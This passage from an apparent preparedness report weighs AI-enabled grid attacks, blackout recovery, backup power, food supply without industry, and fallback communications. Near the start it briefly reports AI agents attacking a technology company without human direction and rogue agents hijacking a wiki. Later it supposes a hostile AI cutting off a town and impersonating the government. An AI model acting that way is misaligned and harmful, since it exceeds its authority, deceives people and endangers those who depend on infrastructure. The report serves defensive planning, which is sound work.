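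Even a capable AI system would find this difficult if it succeeded only some of the time. If it could break into a utility in 30% of attempts, the same rate as in the "Cooling Tower" tests, it would fail at about 70 out of 100 utilities, and any of those failures could alert the rest. Its success rate would probably be lower against real defences.

The main disagreement is over how long the shortage of skilled people will keep protecting the grid. GovAI's study treats the coordination of many attacks as the limiting factor, and Sulmeyer expects AI to ease much the same constraint. The Hugging Face attack partly supports his view, because hundreds of agents coordinated without human direction. But the agents attacked one technology company and did not have to understand physical machinery or keep it off while crews tried to restart it.

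AI may matter less to the countries most able to attack a grid. GovAI's study suggests that the strongest states may already be able to do so, and that fear of retaliation restrains them outside active conflict. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) likewise assumes that a model at the level of Mythos Preview adds little to state operations that need rare access and long periods of stealth. According to GovAI's study, an AI system that could let unskilled criminals carry out the $100 billion attack would probably pose more serious risks in other areas. The study considers a $10 billion attack much easier.

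Forecasts from November 2026 also point towards frequent, smaller disruptions. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, report that AI's supporters and critics agree that cyber disruptions will become a routine part of life. According to a summary by Inc. Russia, their sources think that blacking out a whole region would probably take a national government, and that having thousands of separate power companies might confine the damage to one region of the United States. Attar and Habib (2026), in *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus*, write that the investment firm Bridgewater manages money on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of an economically destabilising cyberattack within a year. That figure covers attacks on any target, including banks and software, so it is not an estimate for the grid.

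### Why duration decides the harm

A blackout of a few hours is mostly an inconvenience, because phones have batteries and hospitals have generators. After several days, generators run short of fuel and water pumps stop. After months, hunger becomes the main danger.

A rough way to compare blackouts is to multiply the number of people affected by the hours they spend without power. The figure for the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal assumes that people were without power for ten hours on average.

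| Blackout | People affected | Duration | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 225,000 | Up to 6 hours | 1.4 million |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | About 60 million | About 10 hours | 600 million |
| GovAI's $100 billion scenario | 100 million | 1 week | 17 billion |
| The whole United States for a year | 340 million | 1 year | 3 trillion |

The $100 billion attack is about 12,000 times as large as the Ukrainian one, which is consistent with GovAI's comparison of four orders of magnitude. A year without power across the United States would be almost 180 times as large as the $100 billion attack. The Iberian blackout affected more than half as many people as GovAI's scenario, so the main difference between them is how long the outage lasts.

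How long a blackout lasts depends mostly on what the attackers break. If they only open switches or shut down generators, operators can restart the grid once they regain control of it. If they destroy large transformers, the wait is much longer, because custom replacements take months or even years, according to Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*. They describe a 2013 sniper attack on a single Californian substation that disabled 17 transformers. Repairs and improvements took about a month and cost roughly $100 million. AI makes no difference to this kind of threat. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) reports that saboteurs in Germany attacked power infrastructure by simple physical means in September 2026.

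Software can sometimes damage machinery too. Denkenberger and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme. In a 2015 scenario from the insurance market Lloyd's of London, hackers damage power generators and leave 93 million Americans without electricity. Insurance Journal puts the possible economic loss at up to $1 trillion, ten times GovAI's figure for a similar number of people. The estimates use different methods, but in the Lloyd's scenario some areas have no power for weeks because the generators need repair.

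### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power stations can't start on their own, because their pumps, fans and controls need electricity first. A black start solves this by restarting the grid from generators that need no outside power. It usually goes as follows:

1. A hydroelectric plant or small gas turbine starts with its own batteries or diesel engine.
2. Operators connect it by a power line to a larger station, which can then start its own equipment.
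3. They reconnect customers in small groups, because too much demand at once would overload the generators and shut them down again.
4. Once two restarted areas run in step, at the same frequency and voltage, operators join them.

Spain and Portugal had to do this on 28 April 2025, after their mainland grids collapsed within seconds. The voltage rose too high, power stations disconnected to avoid damage, and each disconnection made the problem worse. Investigators found no sign of a cyberattack. Spain brought in power from France and Morocco while its own hydroelectric plants restarted areas inside the country. Portugal, whose only neighbour had also lost power, began with one hydroelectric and one gas-fired plant. Its network was running again around midnight, and Spain's by about four in the morning, less than 16 hours after the collapse.

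Nearly everything that made the recovery quick could be missing after an attack. The Iberian grid had little physical damage, whereas attackers might destroy transformers. Spain had neighbours with working grids, but a coordinated attack could black those out too. Spanish operators could also trust their control systems. If malicious software remained in those systems, attackers could switch a substation off again each time a crew restored it. Long delays would make restoring power harder, because the batteries that operate a substation's switches usually last hours rather than weeks.

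### Which backups work

Diesel generators are the most common form of backup power. A generator with no network connection is safe from remote attack, and it may survive an electromagnetic pulse if its controls are simple or shielded. Fuel is the usual limit. A one-megawatt generator at full load burns about 6,500 litres a day, so a 20,000-litre tank lasts about three days. Refilling it takes a working depot, a lorry and a way to pay. The same attackers might also interrupt the fuel supply. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, notes that ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut its fuel lines in the United States. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* describes a hypothetical national outage in which hospitals still have backup power, but ventilators will eventually begin to fail.

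Wood gas and solar panels could replace some of the diesel.

Islanding means running part of a grid on its own generators after cutting it off from the rest. A microgrid is a small local network designed to do this, for example at a hospital or a military base. The difficulty is keeping supply and demand equal from the first second. When demand is too high, the generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls:

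change in frequency per second = f × (supply − demand) / (2 × H × S)

Here f is the normal frequency, S is the capacity of the running generators, and H is how many seconds the energy stored in their spinning parts could supply their full output. Suppose a European town separates from the grid while producing 40 megawatts and using 60. Its running generators have a capacity of 50 megawatts and an H of 4 seconds. The frequency falls at 50 × 20 / (2 × 4 × 50), or 2.5 hertz per second. After one second it has dropped from 50 to 47.5 hertz, about the level at which European power stations may disconnect. Automatic switches therefore have to cut off a third of the demand almost at once.

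Many places with generators or solar panels can't run as an "island", supplying their own power while disconnected from the grid. Ordinary solar installations switch off when the grid fails, partly to protect repair crews, unless the owner has fitted equipment that lets them run alone. An island is safe from malicious software only if its controls are separate from the network under attack, and safe from an electromagnetic pulse only if its electronics survive.

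Spare transformers shorten a blackout when the originals are beyond repair, whether an electromagnetic pulse, a solar storm, a bomb or software destroyed them, but they don't help if attackers have only opened breakers. Even a few spares might be valuable, since CFR cites a scenario in which losing nine transformers causes widespread outages. But large transformers weigh hundreds of tonnes and utilities use many different designs, so a spare may take weeks to move or may not fit.

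Operators used manual controls to end the 2015 blackout in Ukraine. These controls work well against malicious software if the equipment is intact and enough people know how to operate it. Utilities that have automated their substations may have fewer such people. After an electromagnetic pulse, crews could still move many switches by hand, but the devices that detect dangerous currents might no longer work, which would make it risky to turn the power back on.

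Shielding the grid against an electromagnetic pulse does not stop malicious software, which arrives through an ordinary data connection. The fast part of a pulse damages electronics, which utilities can protect with metal enclosures and surge arresters. The slow part drives currents through long power lines and overheats transformers, much as a solar storm does. Devices in a transformer's connection to the ground can block these currents. Frenos recommends separating networks and restricting remote access, which makes cyberattacks harder but leaves the equipment exposed to a pulse.

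| Preparation | Against a pulse | Against malicious software | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel generators | Yes, if the controls survive | Yes, if offline | Fuel |
| Islanding and microgrids | Yes, if the electronics survive | Yes, with separate controls | Enough local generation |
| Black-start plants | Yes, if they and the lines survive | Yes, once operators regain control | Hours to days of careful work |
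| Spare transformers | Yes | Only after physical damage | Cost, transport, matching designs |
| Manual controls | Partly | Yes | Trained staff |
| Shielding and current blockers | Yes | No | Cost |
| Separate networks | No | Yes | Constant upkeep |

Shielding prevents damage from only one cause, so it does not help against others. Most of the preparations that help against both threats are useful after the grid has failed, because they provide power locally or speed up repairs. A government preparing for both an AI-enabled attack and a nuclear war should probably start with those, and keep them disconnected from the networks they back up.

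### What hardening would cost

Denkenberger and colleagues put the cost of hardening the American grid against solar storms and electromagnetic pulses at roughly $20 billion, and they estimate about $100 billion for the whole world. The American figure comes from 2014 congressional testimony by Peter Vincent Pry, a prominent campaigner for protection against pulses.

The $20 billion excludes protection against cyberattacks, which would cost more, according to the paper, though it gives no estimate. That omission matters a great deal for AI scenarios because much of the money would buy shielding. Software protection is also harder to price because attackers keep adapting. A current blocker that works against one solar storm should work against the next, but utilities have to keep finding and fixing flaws in their software. Attar and Habib report that the average time between the disclosure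 of a flaw and its first use by attackers has fallen from a month to 11 days.

Utilities often can't move that fast. Sabin writes that many are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading industrial systems can interrupt service. Inc. Russia's summary attributes most of a recent run of outages, including failures at Microsoft and an American bank, to attempts to protect systems against future threats rather than to hackers.

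The US Department of Energy has a five-year programme, Project Armor, to assess important energy sites and improve their physical and cyber security. Denkenberger and colleagues would prefer to prevent a grid collapse, but they doubt that governments will pay for full protection. They recommend a backup plan for feeding people without electricity or industry, both until any protection is complete and in case it fails.

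## Feeding people when the grid is down

Farmers can still grow ordinary crops during a long blackout because, unlike nuclear winter, it doesn't block sunlight. Most of the factory-made foods in nuclear-winter plans can't be produced without power. The preparations that still help are mostly the simple ones: rationing, eating the grain that now goes to animals and biofuel, and producing food by hand.

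How much a country needs these measures depends on how long the outage lasts. In the first weeks and months, the main problem is getting existing food to people. If industry is still down when farmers plant the next crops, harvests shrink as well.

### How a blackout reaches the plate

The food supply depends on electricity at many points, which fail at different speeds:

- Within hours, refrigerators and freezers start to warm. Chilled and frozen foods are the most vulnerable, according to The Food Institute's *Blackouts in the Forecast for Summer*.
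- Shops lose card payments and online orders at about the same time. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025), a study of the economic cost of outages, lists lost access to businesses, discarded goods and broken supply chains among the effects.
- Within days, taps run dry in many places, and filling stations without generators can't pump fuel out of their tanks.
- Within weeks, lorries run short of diesel, because oil wells and refineries need electricity too.
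- By the next growing season, farmers lack fertiliser and pesticides, and fields that depend on powered pumps go dry. Farmers irrigate only about a fifth of cultivated land, but that land produces 40% of the world's food.

Some of these failures prolong others. Repair crews without fuel can't reach damaged lines, and refineries can't make more fuel until the crews restore their power. Ivanov (2022), in *Blackout and supply chains*, warns that a long blackout can be fatal for production, logistics and shops.

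### Weeks without power, or a year

*Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain* (Blouin, Herwix and colleagues, 2024) models how such failures combine. The model links five kinds of infrastructure: the electric grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce. It calculates step by step how a shortage in one reduces the others, including feedback that worsens the original shortage. The researchers checked the model against Venezuela's 2019 blackouts, then used it to simulate two much larger outages in the United States.

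If a cyberattack severely damaged the grid and power returned within a few weeks or months, people would eat substantially less. There would probably still be enough calories for everyone if the authorities shared the food fairly. If an electromagnetic pulse blacked out most of the continental United States and recovery took a year, the blackout could cause famine.

The hopeful result for the cyberattack depends heavily on sharing food fairly. Richards estimated that stored food in the United States would last at least 21 months with strict rationing, but that estimate assumed working industry. Much of the food is maize and soybeans in silos far from the big cities, and someone would have to move, mill and distribute it without normal payments or deliveries. For an outage of this length, a country needs ration plans, paper vouchers and a reserve of diesel for food lorries. New seaweed farms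 would start producing too late to help much.

The two cases differ mainly in how long the power is off. If an AI-enabled attack destroyed hundreds of transformers, the outage could last as long as in the pulse case, and the famine result would be the relevant one.

The researchers tested their model on Venezuela's blackouts, which lasted days, so a year-long outage is far outside the conditions they tested. They describe the work as a first attempt. The broad finding that hunger worsens as an outage continues is much more reliable than any particular date for the start of famine.

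### Harvests without industry

If industry failed worldwide, crop yields would fall in two steps. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf and colleagues estimate the losses for wheat, maize, rice and soybeans, which supply 57% of the calories people eat. They divided the world's farmland into cells about nine kilometres across and used a statistical model to relate today's yields in each cell to nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, allowing for climate and soil. They then cut the inputs in the model and recalculated the yields.

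In the first year, powered irrigation stops, but farmers still have stocks of other inputs. The world's stored diesel is equivalent to about 147 million tonnes of oil, and farming uses 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. The diesel could run the world's farms for about 16 months if they got nearly all of it and essential transport ran on petrol. But lorries, ships and hospital generators would also need diesel.

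Leftover fertiliser stocks contain about 14.5 million tonnes of nitrogen, against normal use of 118.8 million, so each field gets roughly 12% of its usual amount. The researchers assume a similar cut for pesticides.

After the first year, the stocks are gone. Cattle pull the ploughs, and their manure supplies the only nitrogen that farmers add. The study assumes one animal for every five hectares, each producing manure that contains about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year. That gives 8 kilograms per hectare, while intensive wheat farms often use more than 100.

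| Crop | Yield loss while stocks last | Yield loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |

Soybeans do well at first because bacteria in their roots take nitrogen from the air. They suffer later, when tractors stop.

Crop losses are largest where farming is most industrial. North America and Oceania lose about 30% in the first year and 48% later, and parts of Central Europe lose up to 75%. Africa loses about 26% in both periods because many of its farmers already use few inputs. But its yields are lower to begin with, and losses elsewhere would still affect countries that import grain.

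These estimated losses are probably too low. The model is based on data from places where people already farm without machines and chemicals. Those farmers have draft animals, suitable seed and a lifetime of practice, and a maize grower in Iowa would start with none of these. Moersdorf and colleagues lacked adequate worldwide data on seed, crop varieties and farmers' knowledge, and they expect that including these factors would mostly increase the losses. The model also overestimates yields in places where they are very low. For rice, it implausibly predicts a gain of over 10% when farmers stop using pesticides, which the researchers suspect comes from faulty or mismatched data. The small loss for rice is therefore the least reliable figure in the table.

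### Trade when every exporter loses

The countries that rely most on industrial inputs also tend to export the most food. Jehn and colleagues put the yields from the later period into their food trade model and compared the results with those for a nuclear war that produces 37 million tonnes of soot. The two catastrophes cut wheat yields by a similar amount in the median country, but they affect trade differently.

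The war cuts imports by 50% to 100%, mainly because a few big exporters in the north lose nearly everything. Infrastructure loss spreads the damage more evenly, and most countries lose 25% to 50% of their imports overall. For wheat alone, the usual loss is 20% to 30%, though some countries in Africa and Europe lose 40% to 60%. Most countries keep their present trading partners. If both catastrophes happen together, many countries lose 70% to 100%.

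The model uses a simple rule:

exports afterwards = exports today × (1 − share of yield lost)

Suppose a country harvests 100 million tonnes of grain, exports 40 million and loses 48% of its yield. Under the rule, it would export about 21 million tonnes and keep 31 million for domestic uses that now take 60 million. A real government would be tempted to keep all 52 million. It could free up some grain by feeding less to animals, but only if it acted quickly. Jehn and colleagues leave out export bans and describe their results as the minimum change to expect.

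They also leave out the loss of transport, which matters more in a blackout than in a nuclear winter. Ships need fuel, and ports need power for cranes and grain elevators. The researchers accept that losing infrastructure could therefore be worse than losing sunlight, although sunlight loss looks worse judging by the yield results alone. They mention refitting ships with sails and running engines on wood gas as possible remedies.

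Trade would be more useful if the blackout affected only one region, because other countries would still have fuel and surplus food. But Denkenberger and colleagues say it is uncertain whether those countries would help the affected region, do nothing or conquer it.

### Foods that need industry, sunlight or neither

García Martínez and colleagues compare how well resilient foods would withstand the two kinds of loss, and they describe what each food requires in enough detail to sort the foods roughly.

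| What the food needs | Examples | Under a dark sky | With a dead grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry, but not sunlight | Single-cell protein, sugar from wood, fats made from oil | Works | Stops |
| Sunlight, but not much industry | Ordinary crops, including legumes; algae in open ponds | Fails in many regions | Works at lower yields |
| Some of both | Plastic-covered greenhouses | Works if there is enough light | Existing ones work; building more is hard |
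| Little of either | Seaweed, shellfish, mushrooms, leaf protein, simple fishing | Partly works | Partly works |

The foods in the last row are the most versatile, but they currently provide few calories. World mushroom production in 2021 would cover only about 0.2% of people's calorie needs, because mushrooms are mostly water. Fishing supplies about 1.7%. Mussels and other shellfish grow on ropes and feed on plankton, which suffers less from weak sunlight than land crops do. Farming them along all suitable coasts might provide 7%.

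Seaweed has more potential. Korean farmers grew it on bamboo frames in the 1600s, so a village could do the same without electricity. It could not match the scale of the nuclear-winter plans, which depend on factory-made rope.

Leaf protein is the least familiar of these foods. A household can make it with simple equipment by crushing leaves, pressing out the juice, heating it until the protein clots, and then separating and drying the solids. Crop leaves and stalks in Nigeria could yield enough for 3.9 to 18.1 million people, some of it by way of animal feed, according to a study cited by García Martínez and colleagues. The upper figure assumes very efficient processing. The work is slow, and the product tastes bitter and grassy. Many leaves are also toxic, so someone has to identify the safe ones before people depend on them.

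These foods also compete for raw materials. Draft cattle eat straw and leaves, mushrooms can grow on the same waste, and a field loses nutrients if farmers remove all of it, so the estimates for each food can't all come true at once.

Redirecting animal feed and biofuel crops to people requires no new food, and it carries over from nuclear winter to a grid failure better than any measure in the table. Without refrigeration, however, farmers would have to dry, salt or smoke the meat of the animals they could no longer feed.

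### Farming by hand

In a long blackout, most food would have to come from ordinary fields. *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) proposes ways to farm them without industry, as do Denkenberger and colleagues in later work.

Legumes such as peas, beans and peanuts replace part of the missing nitrogen fertiliser. Their roots and leaves can add nitrogen to the soil for the next grain crop. Planting many more legumes means less room for wheat and maize, but they also provide protein that people would otherwise get from meat.

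Wood ash supplies phosphorus and potassium but almost no nitrogen, which escapes in the smoke, so farmers would also need legumes. The proposals include burning wood from landfills. To clear new land without chainsaws, people could cut a ring of bark from each tree, wait for it to die and dry, and burn it where it stands. The ash would fertilise the new field.

Animals would replace tractors. Farmers cultivate about 1.65 billion hectares worldwide, so they would need about 330 million animals at one for every five hectares. There were 1.44 billion cattle in 2014, which is enough, but most have never pulled a plough, and many live far from the grain fields. Farmers would also need yokes, harnesses and ploughs, which few workshops now make. Tractors could run on the remaining year's supply of diesel while people make this equipment and train the animals.

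Some farm machines might keep running for longer on biodiesel. Researchers in New Zealand have proposed growing rapeseed to make it if fuel imports stop, and using it to farm crops such as wheat that yield a lot of food per litre of fuel. This would still need a small facility to process the oil.

Growing food near towns reduces the need for transport. Potatoes, yams, sweet potatoes, lentils and groundnuts suit this land because they give many calories per hectare. Families can also move from cities to farming districts, where they no longer need deliveries and can help with the harvest.

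Governments could write plans for this in advance. García Martínez and colleagues suggest a "reverse roadmap" for returning temporarily to simpler farming, water and energy systems. It could draw on Cuba's experience after the Soviet Union collapsed, although they warn that no historical case matches a global loss of industry.

### Could pre-industrial yields feed everyone?

Cole and colleagues conclude that these methods could feed everyone. They add that extracting food from crop waste, fishing from wind-powered ships and planting more land could feed the world several times over.

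A rough calculation supports the basic claim. Today's crops contain about 5,530 kcal per person per day before any go to animals or fuel. If all crops lost 48%, the worst average loss for any crop in the later study, about 2,900 kcal would remain, or 2,600 after 10% waste. People need 2,100. If yields fell by 60%, as the earlier work estimated, about 2,000 would remain after waste, slightly too little. Extra land or leaf protein could close that gap. But if animal feed and biofuel kept their present 45% share of crops, even the 48% loss would leave people only about 1,400 kcal after waste.

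The claim that these methods could feed the world several times over is much weaker, because it depends on new foods and new farmland working at very large scale when transport, tools and fuel are scarce.

Transport is a serious problem even for the basic claim. Denkenberger and colleagues put pre-industrial yields at about 1.3 tonnes of dry food per hectare, which at 4 million kcal per tonne feeds about six people after waste. A city of 10 million would therefore need around 1.6 million hectares. If crops covered a third of the surrounding land, the fields would stretch about 125 kilometres in every direction, not counting those needed to feed rural people.

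The city would need about 5,800 tonnes of dry food a day. If an ox cart carries one tonne and covers 20 kilometres a day, the average round trip would take about eight days, so the city would need nearly 50,000 carts on the road at all times. A well-organised country might build that many in a year, but it would also have to move firewood, feed the oxen and supply every other large city in the same way.

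Moving half the residents out would halve the number of carts needed, but the people who leave would need shelter, clean water and the consent of the districts that receive them. *Providing Non-food Needs if Industry is Disabled* (Abdelkhaliq, Denkenberger and colleagues, 2016) finds that nearly everyone could have water, sanitation, shelter, health care and transport in the short and medium term. Like the food estimates, this finding describes what is technically possible, and a frightened population might not manage it.

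Farming skill is harder to measure. Farming by hand once took most of the population, and few people in rich countries now know how to do it. For future research, Denkenberger and colleagues propose looking for any experiments on how much inexperienced people can grow by hand, and testing how quickly workshops could make hand and animal-drawn tools. Without this evidence, there is little reason to expect beginners to match the yields of experienced peasants in their first season.

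Even farmers with the necessary skills could lack suitable seed. Most maize grows from hybrid seed that farmers buy every year, and seed saved from a hybrid crop gives a less reliable harvest. There may not be enough seed of traditional varieties to plant all of today's fields. Storing such seed and printed instructions for making tools would be a cheap way to prepare. Neither needs electricity, and an attacker can't destroy them over a network.

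### When a pandemic keeps workers at home

AI could also cause infrastructure loss without a cyberattack on a power company. García Martínez and colleagues note that leading AI scientists fear it could help people develop new biological weapons. A sufficiently deadly disease could stop the grid by leaving too few people to run it.

Denkenberger and colleagues describe how this might happen. Their scenario involves a new pathogen of unspecified origin, but the later steps would be the same if someone had designed it with AI:

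1. Illness, death, quarantine and fear keep grid workers at home.
2. Over several weeks, the remaining crews fall behind on storm repairs, and small blackouts spread.
3. Supply and demand drift out of balance, and power stations shut down to protect themselves. Too few staff are available to restart them.
4. Phones, the internet, water systems and fuel production fail. Deliveries stop, including deliveries of spare parts for the grid.
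5. People in cities run out of food and water. Unrest and mass flight break society into smaller and smaller groups.

This scenario is hypothetical, and COVID-19 did not come close to causing it. Moersdorf and colleagues say the disease would have to be considerably deadlier. Governments could also send soldiers to fill vacant posts, although running a power station takes training.

The grid's equipment would survive, so this case is more hopeful than an electromagnetic pulse, after which people might have to wait years for new transformers. Power could return once enough trained people were willing and able to work, but that could take a long time if many of them had died.

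The disease would make the food measures harder to carry out. Moving city residents to the countryside could bring the infection to districts that had escaped it, and queues for rations could also spread it. Farming by hand needs far more workers, and many people would be sick.

Food and water already in people's homes would be more useful than in other blackouts, because they would help families avoid other people and the disease. The scenario includes a public warning, after the first small outages, that larger ones are likely within two days and that people should store water and eat sparingly. Two days is long enough to fill bottles, but not for a whole city to buy weeks of food. The most useful stores might be those at power stations and control centres, since operators who can eat and sleep at work are less likely to catch the disease and more likely to keep the power on.

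## Communications when the internet and mobile networks fail or cannot be trusted

Rationing food, moving people out of cities and restarting a power grid all depend on reliable communications. In some disasters nobody can send messages, while in others messages still arrive but an AI system may have forged or altered them.

Plans for nuclear war mostly address lost communications rather than forged messages, because the main threat they consider is an electromagnetic pulse, which destroys equipment. A hostile AI could cause both problems, for example by cutting off a town and then impersonating the government when the town calls for help. Radios and couriers can carry messages when networks fail, but they offer little protection against forgery unless people have agreed in advance how to verify who is speaking.

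### Why phones, internet and emergency calls fail together

A mobile phone connects by radio to a nearby mast. The mast passes the call to the operator's core network, the routers and servers that direct traffic. Many operators run home internet and landline calls through the same core, so one fault there can stop services that look independent.

This happened on 8 July 2022 at Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies. According to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian regulator, the failure developed as follows:

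1. Rogers was upgrading its core in seven phases and had rated the work high-risk. After the early phases went well, its risk-scoring software downgraded the sixth to low-risk, so staff could skip laboratory tests and senior approval.
2. At 4:43 in the morning, staff deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core.
3. The core routers had no overload limit. The flood of data used up their memory and processing power, and they crashed within minutes.
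4. More than 12 million customers lost mobile, home phone and internet services, and electronic payments failed too. The outage lasted about 26 hours.

Many Rogers customers could not call 9-1-1, even though other operators' networks were working. The Rogers masts were still transmitting, so most phones stayed connected to them instead of switching to another operator. Public alerts reached the company's computers but not its customers' phones. Most Rogers radio and television stations could not receive the alerts either, because they relied on the same network.

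The failure also slowed its own repair. Engineers normally reached the routers remotely through the core that had crashed, and they called each other on Rogers phones. The company had to send people to the sites, along with SIM cards from other operators. Engineers took about 14 hours to find the cause, and then had to let phones reconnect gradually, since millions of devices registering at once could have overloaded the network again.

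Nobody attacked Rogers, but malicious software with access to the same routers could have deleted the same filter. Rogers has since built a separate network for managing its equipment, given its crisis staff backup phones and started to split its mobile and home internet cores. These steps limit the damage from a mistake inside one company, but several supposedly independent systems could still fail at once from a shared cause (a common-mode failure). In May 2025, customers of all the major Spanish operators lost calls, texts and mobile data after what was reportedly a network update by one company, according to ITPro's *Telefónica resolves Spanish mobile network outage*. The emergency number stopped working in some regions.

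### How long the masts stay on

During a blackout, mobile service usually lasts for hours at most. Around 20% of British mast sites have at least one hour of backup power, and 5% have at least six hours, according to *Mobile RAN power resilience* (2025), a report by the communications regulator Ofcom. In a nationwide one-hour power cut, about two-thirds of people could still make an emergency call, because phones can use any operator's mast for such calls.

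The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal followed this pattern. Small sites failed within half an hour, and larger ones went down as their four-to-six-hour batteries ran out, according to TelecomLead's *Power supply now the decisive battleground for mobile network resilience*. In Portugal, the share of users with no service rose from under 0.1% to over 10% within two hours. Late that evening it exceeded 60% across the worst-hit areas, according to *From Vulnerability to Resilience*, an analysis by the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body.

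Ofcom estimates that keeping emergency calls available to almost everyone in Britain for four hours during a power cut would cost about £1 billion. Four hours is a reasonable target for ordinary faults, since about 90% of British power cuts last between three minutes and three hours, but it would make almost no difference in a blackout lasting weeks. Switzerland has considered requiring 72 hours, at an estimated cost of 145 million francs a year, but its operators opposed the requirement. Ofcom's updated guidance sets no fixed number of hours for mobile sites, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

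### What can replace them

No single fallback does everything a phone does. The table gives typical figures, which vary with equipment and terrain.

| Fallback | Range | Capacity | Power needed | Main weak points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast radio | Tens of kilometres on FM, hundreds on medium wave | Speech to any number of listeners | Often kilowatts to transmit; small batteries to listen | Few transmitters; listeners can't reply |
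| Shortwave and amateur radio | Hundreds of kilometres, or across oceans | Speech or slow text | About 100 watts to transmit | Solar storms; jamming; needs skill |
| Satellite links | Almost anywhere with open sky | From short texts to fast internet | Up to about 100 watts for a dish | Depends on a company and its ground stations |
| Local mesh networks | A neighbourhood or city | Short texts | Under a watt per device | Too few devices; easily congested |
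| Couriers | About 40 km a day without motor vehicles | Paper or memory cards in bulk | None | Slow; roads may be unsafe |

Broadcast radio is the quickest way to tell many people the same thing. WorldDAB's *Radio, key to the 2025 blackout* (2025) praises radio's performance in Spain while phones and internet were down. WorldDAB promotes digital radio, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but one transmitter with a generator can serve a whole city of battery radios.

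Shortwave radio covers much longer distances, but it is slow. In *LRDR*, Huxley (2026) presented an Australian industry audience with digital sets that carry 1,200 bits per second in weaker conditions and 2,400 in good ones. A page of 3,000 characters contains about 24,000 bits, so it would take 10 to 20 seconds to send. A two-megabyte photograph would take about two to four hours. Shortwave is therefore suitable for orders, warnings and written instructions, but too slow for nearly everything else people do online.

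Beginners can learn to set up a shortwave radio station. Rhizomatica, which helps remote communities build their own networks, reports that Indigenous technicians and other local people in the Ecuadorian Amazon installed 40 solar-powered stations after three-day workshops in 2020. According to PITG's *A mobile phone tower in the countryside* (2025), many of the people Rhizomatica wanted to reach couldn't afford an internet provider, and had no easy way to pay one even if they could. City residents with satellite subscriptions might also have no easy way to pay if banks stopped working.

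Satellite links avoid local cables and masts, and Japan uses them widely as a backup after earthquakes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Iberian Blackout Highlights Gaps in Telecom Network Resiliency*. Some new phones can connect to satellites directly, but Ofcom said in early 2025 that this service needed more investigation before anyone could treat it as a substitute for backup power at masts. Satellites suit an AI emergency less well than a storm because the operator updates the terminals' software remotely, so an attacker inside the company could disable many terminals at once. In a nuclear war, explosions high above the atmosphere could damage the satellites themselves.

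In a mesh network, each device passes on messages for its neighbours, so the network does not depend on a central mast. The Institute for Security and Technology has studied meshes for communication between governments in a nuclear crisis. Its *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications* (2025) credits them with helping emergency crews in Manhattan after the attacks of 11 September 2001 knocked out the main networks. Cheap versions cost around $20 and let a phone send texts without using the telephone network, according to the digital rights group EFF. Their capacity is limited. If each text takes one second to send, the people sharing a channel can send at most 86,400 a day in total, and relaying texts lowers that number.

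Couriers are slow but can carry a lot of data. Carrying a 64-gigabyte memory card 40 kilometres in a day transfers data at an average of about 6 million bits per second, around 2,500 times the faster shortwave rate. A courier could deliver a complete library of repair manuals, but a question and its answer would take two days.

All of these need people who have practised with them. Some Spanish ambulance services still had older radios during the 2025 blackout, but their staff often didn't know how to use them.

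### The $5 million shortwave proposal

Denkenberger and colleagues' 2021 plan for surviving the loss of industry includes a worldwide radio backup called REtaining Civilization Using Radio (RECUR). It would cost about $5 million and provide 10 large stations that can send and receive across oceans, plus 4,000 smaller receivers. All of them would have backup power, and each receiver would connect to a laptop and printer. Owners would test the equipment regularly and keep it disconnected from the grid to protect it from an electromagnetic pulse.

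After a collapse, the network would operate in stages:

1. The large stations announce as fast as possible that a plan exists and that people need not panic.
2. They send instructions for finding water, shelter and food, which the receivers print. These might explain how to disinfect water with bleach or sunlight, build a wood-burning stove, or convert a car so that an animal can pull it.
3. People carry the printed sheets to the surrounding area.
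4. Over the following months, technicians collect undamaged radios and generators so that many cities can reply. Horses and heliographs, which signal with reflected sunlight, could cover some of the shorter distances.

Until cities could reply, the senders would not know whether their instructions were working, and could keep directing people towards a district whose wells had run dry.

The researchers estimate that 80% of the world's population would live within about 40 kilometres of a station, a day's journey without motor vehicles. That figure comes from an unpublished mapping study, but it is plausible because most people live close together on a small part of the land. A circle with a 40-kilometre radius covers about 5,000 square kilometres, so 4,000 circles that did not overlap would cover 20 million square kilometres, roughly 15% of the land outside Antarctica.

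People living within 40 kilometres of a printer could still be without the instructions. Each receiver would serve about 1.5 million people on average. A printer producing 20 pages a minute for ten hours a day would make 12,000 sheets a day, or one for every 130 people, and would soon run out of paper and ink. The network would in practice deliver messages to towns, which would need noticeboards, loudspeakers or local radio to reach households.

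The budget is also tight. Even if the ten large stations were free, $5 million would leave only $1,250 for each receiver and its backup power. The plan may therefore depend on laptops and printers that people already own, which an electromagnetic pulse could destroy unless somebody had stored them safely too.

Amateur radio operators could make the network much stronger. There are about three million worldwide, although this estimate comes from a 2004 handbook. If the share licensed for shortwave is the same everywhere as in the United States, there could be 1.5 million shortwave stations. Denkenberger and colleagues leave these out of their budget because nobody knows how many operators keep a radio and its power supply unplugged. If even 1% do, that would be 15,000 two-way stations. Finding and registering them might help more than buying additional receivers. Rivers, also of ALLFED, argues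 for a backup network that would keep important channels open during a disaster, which would do more than handing out flyers.

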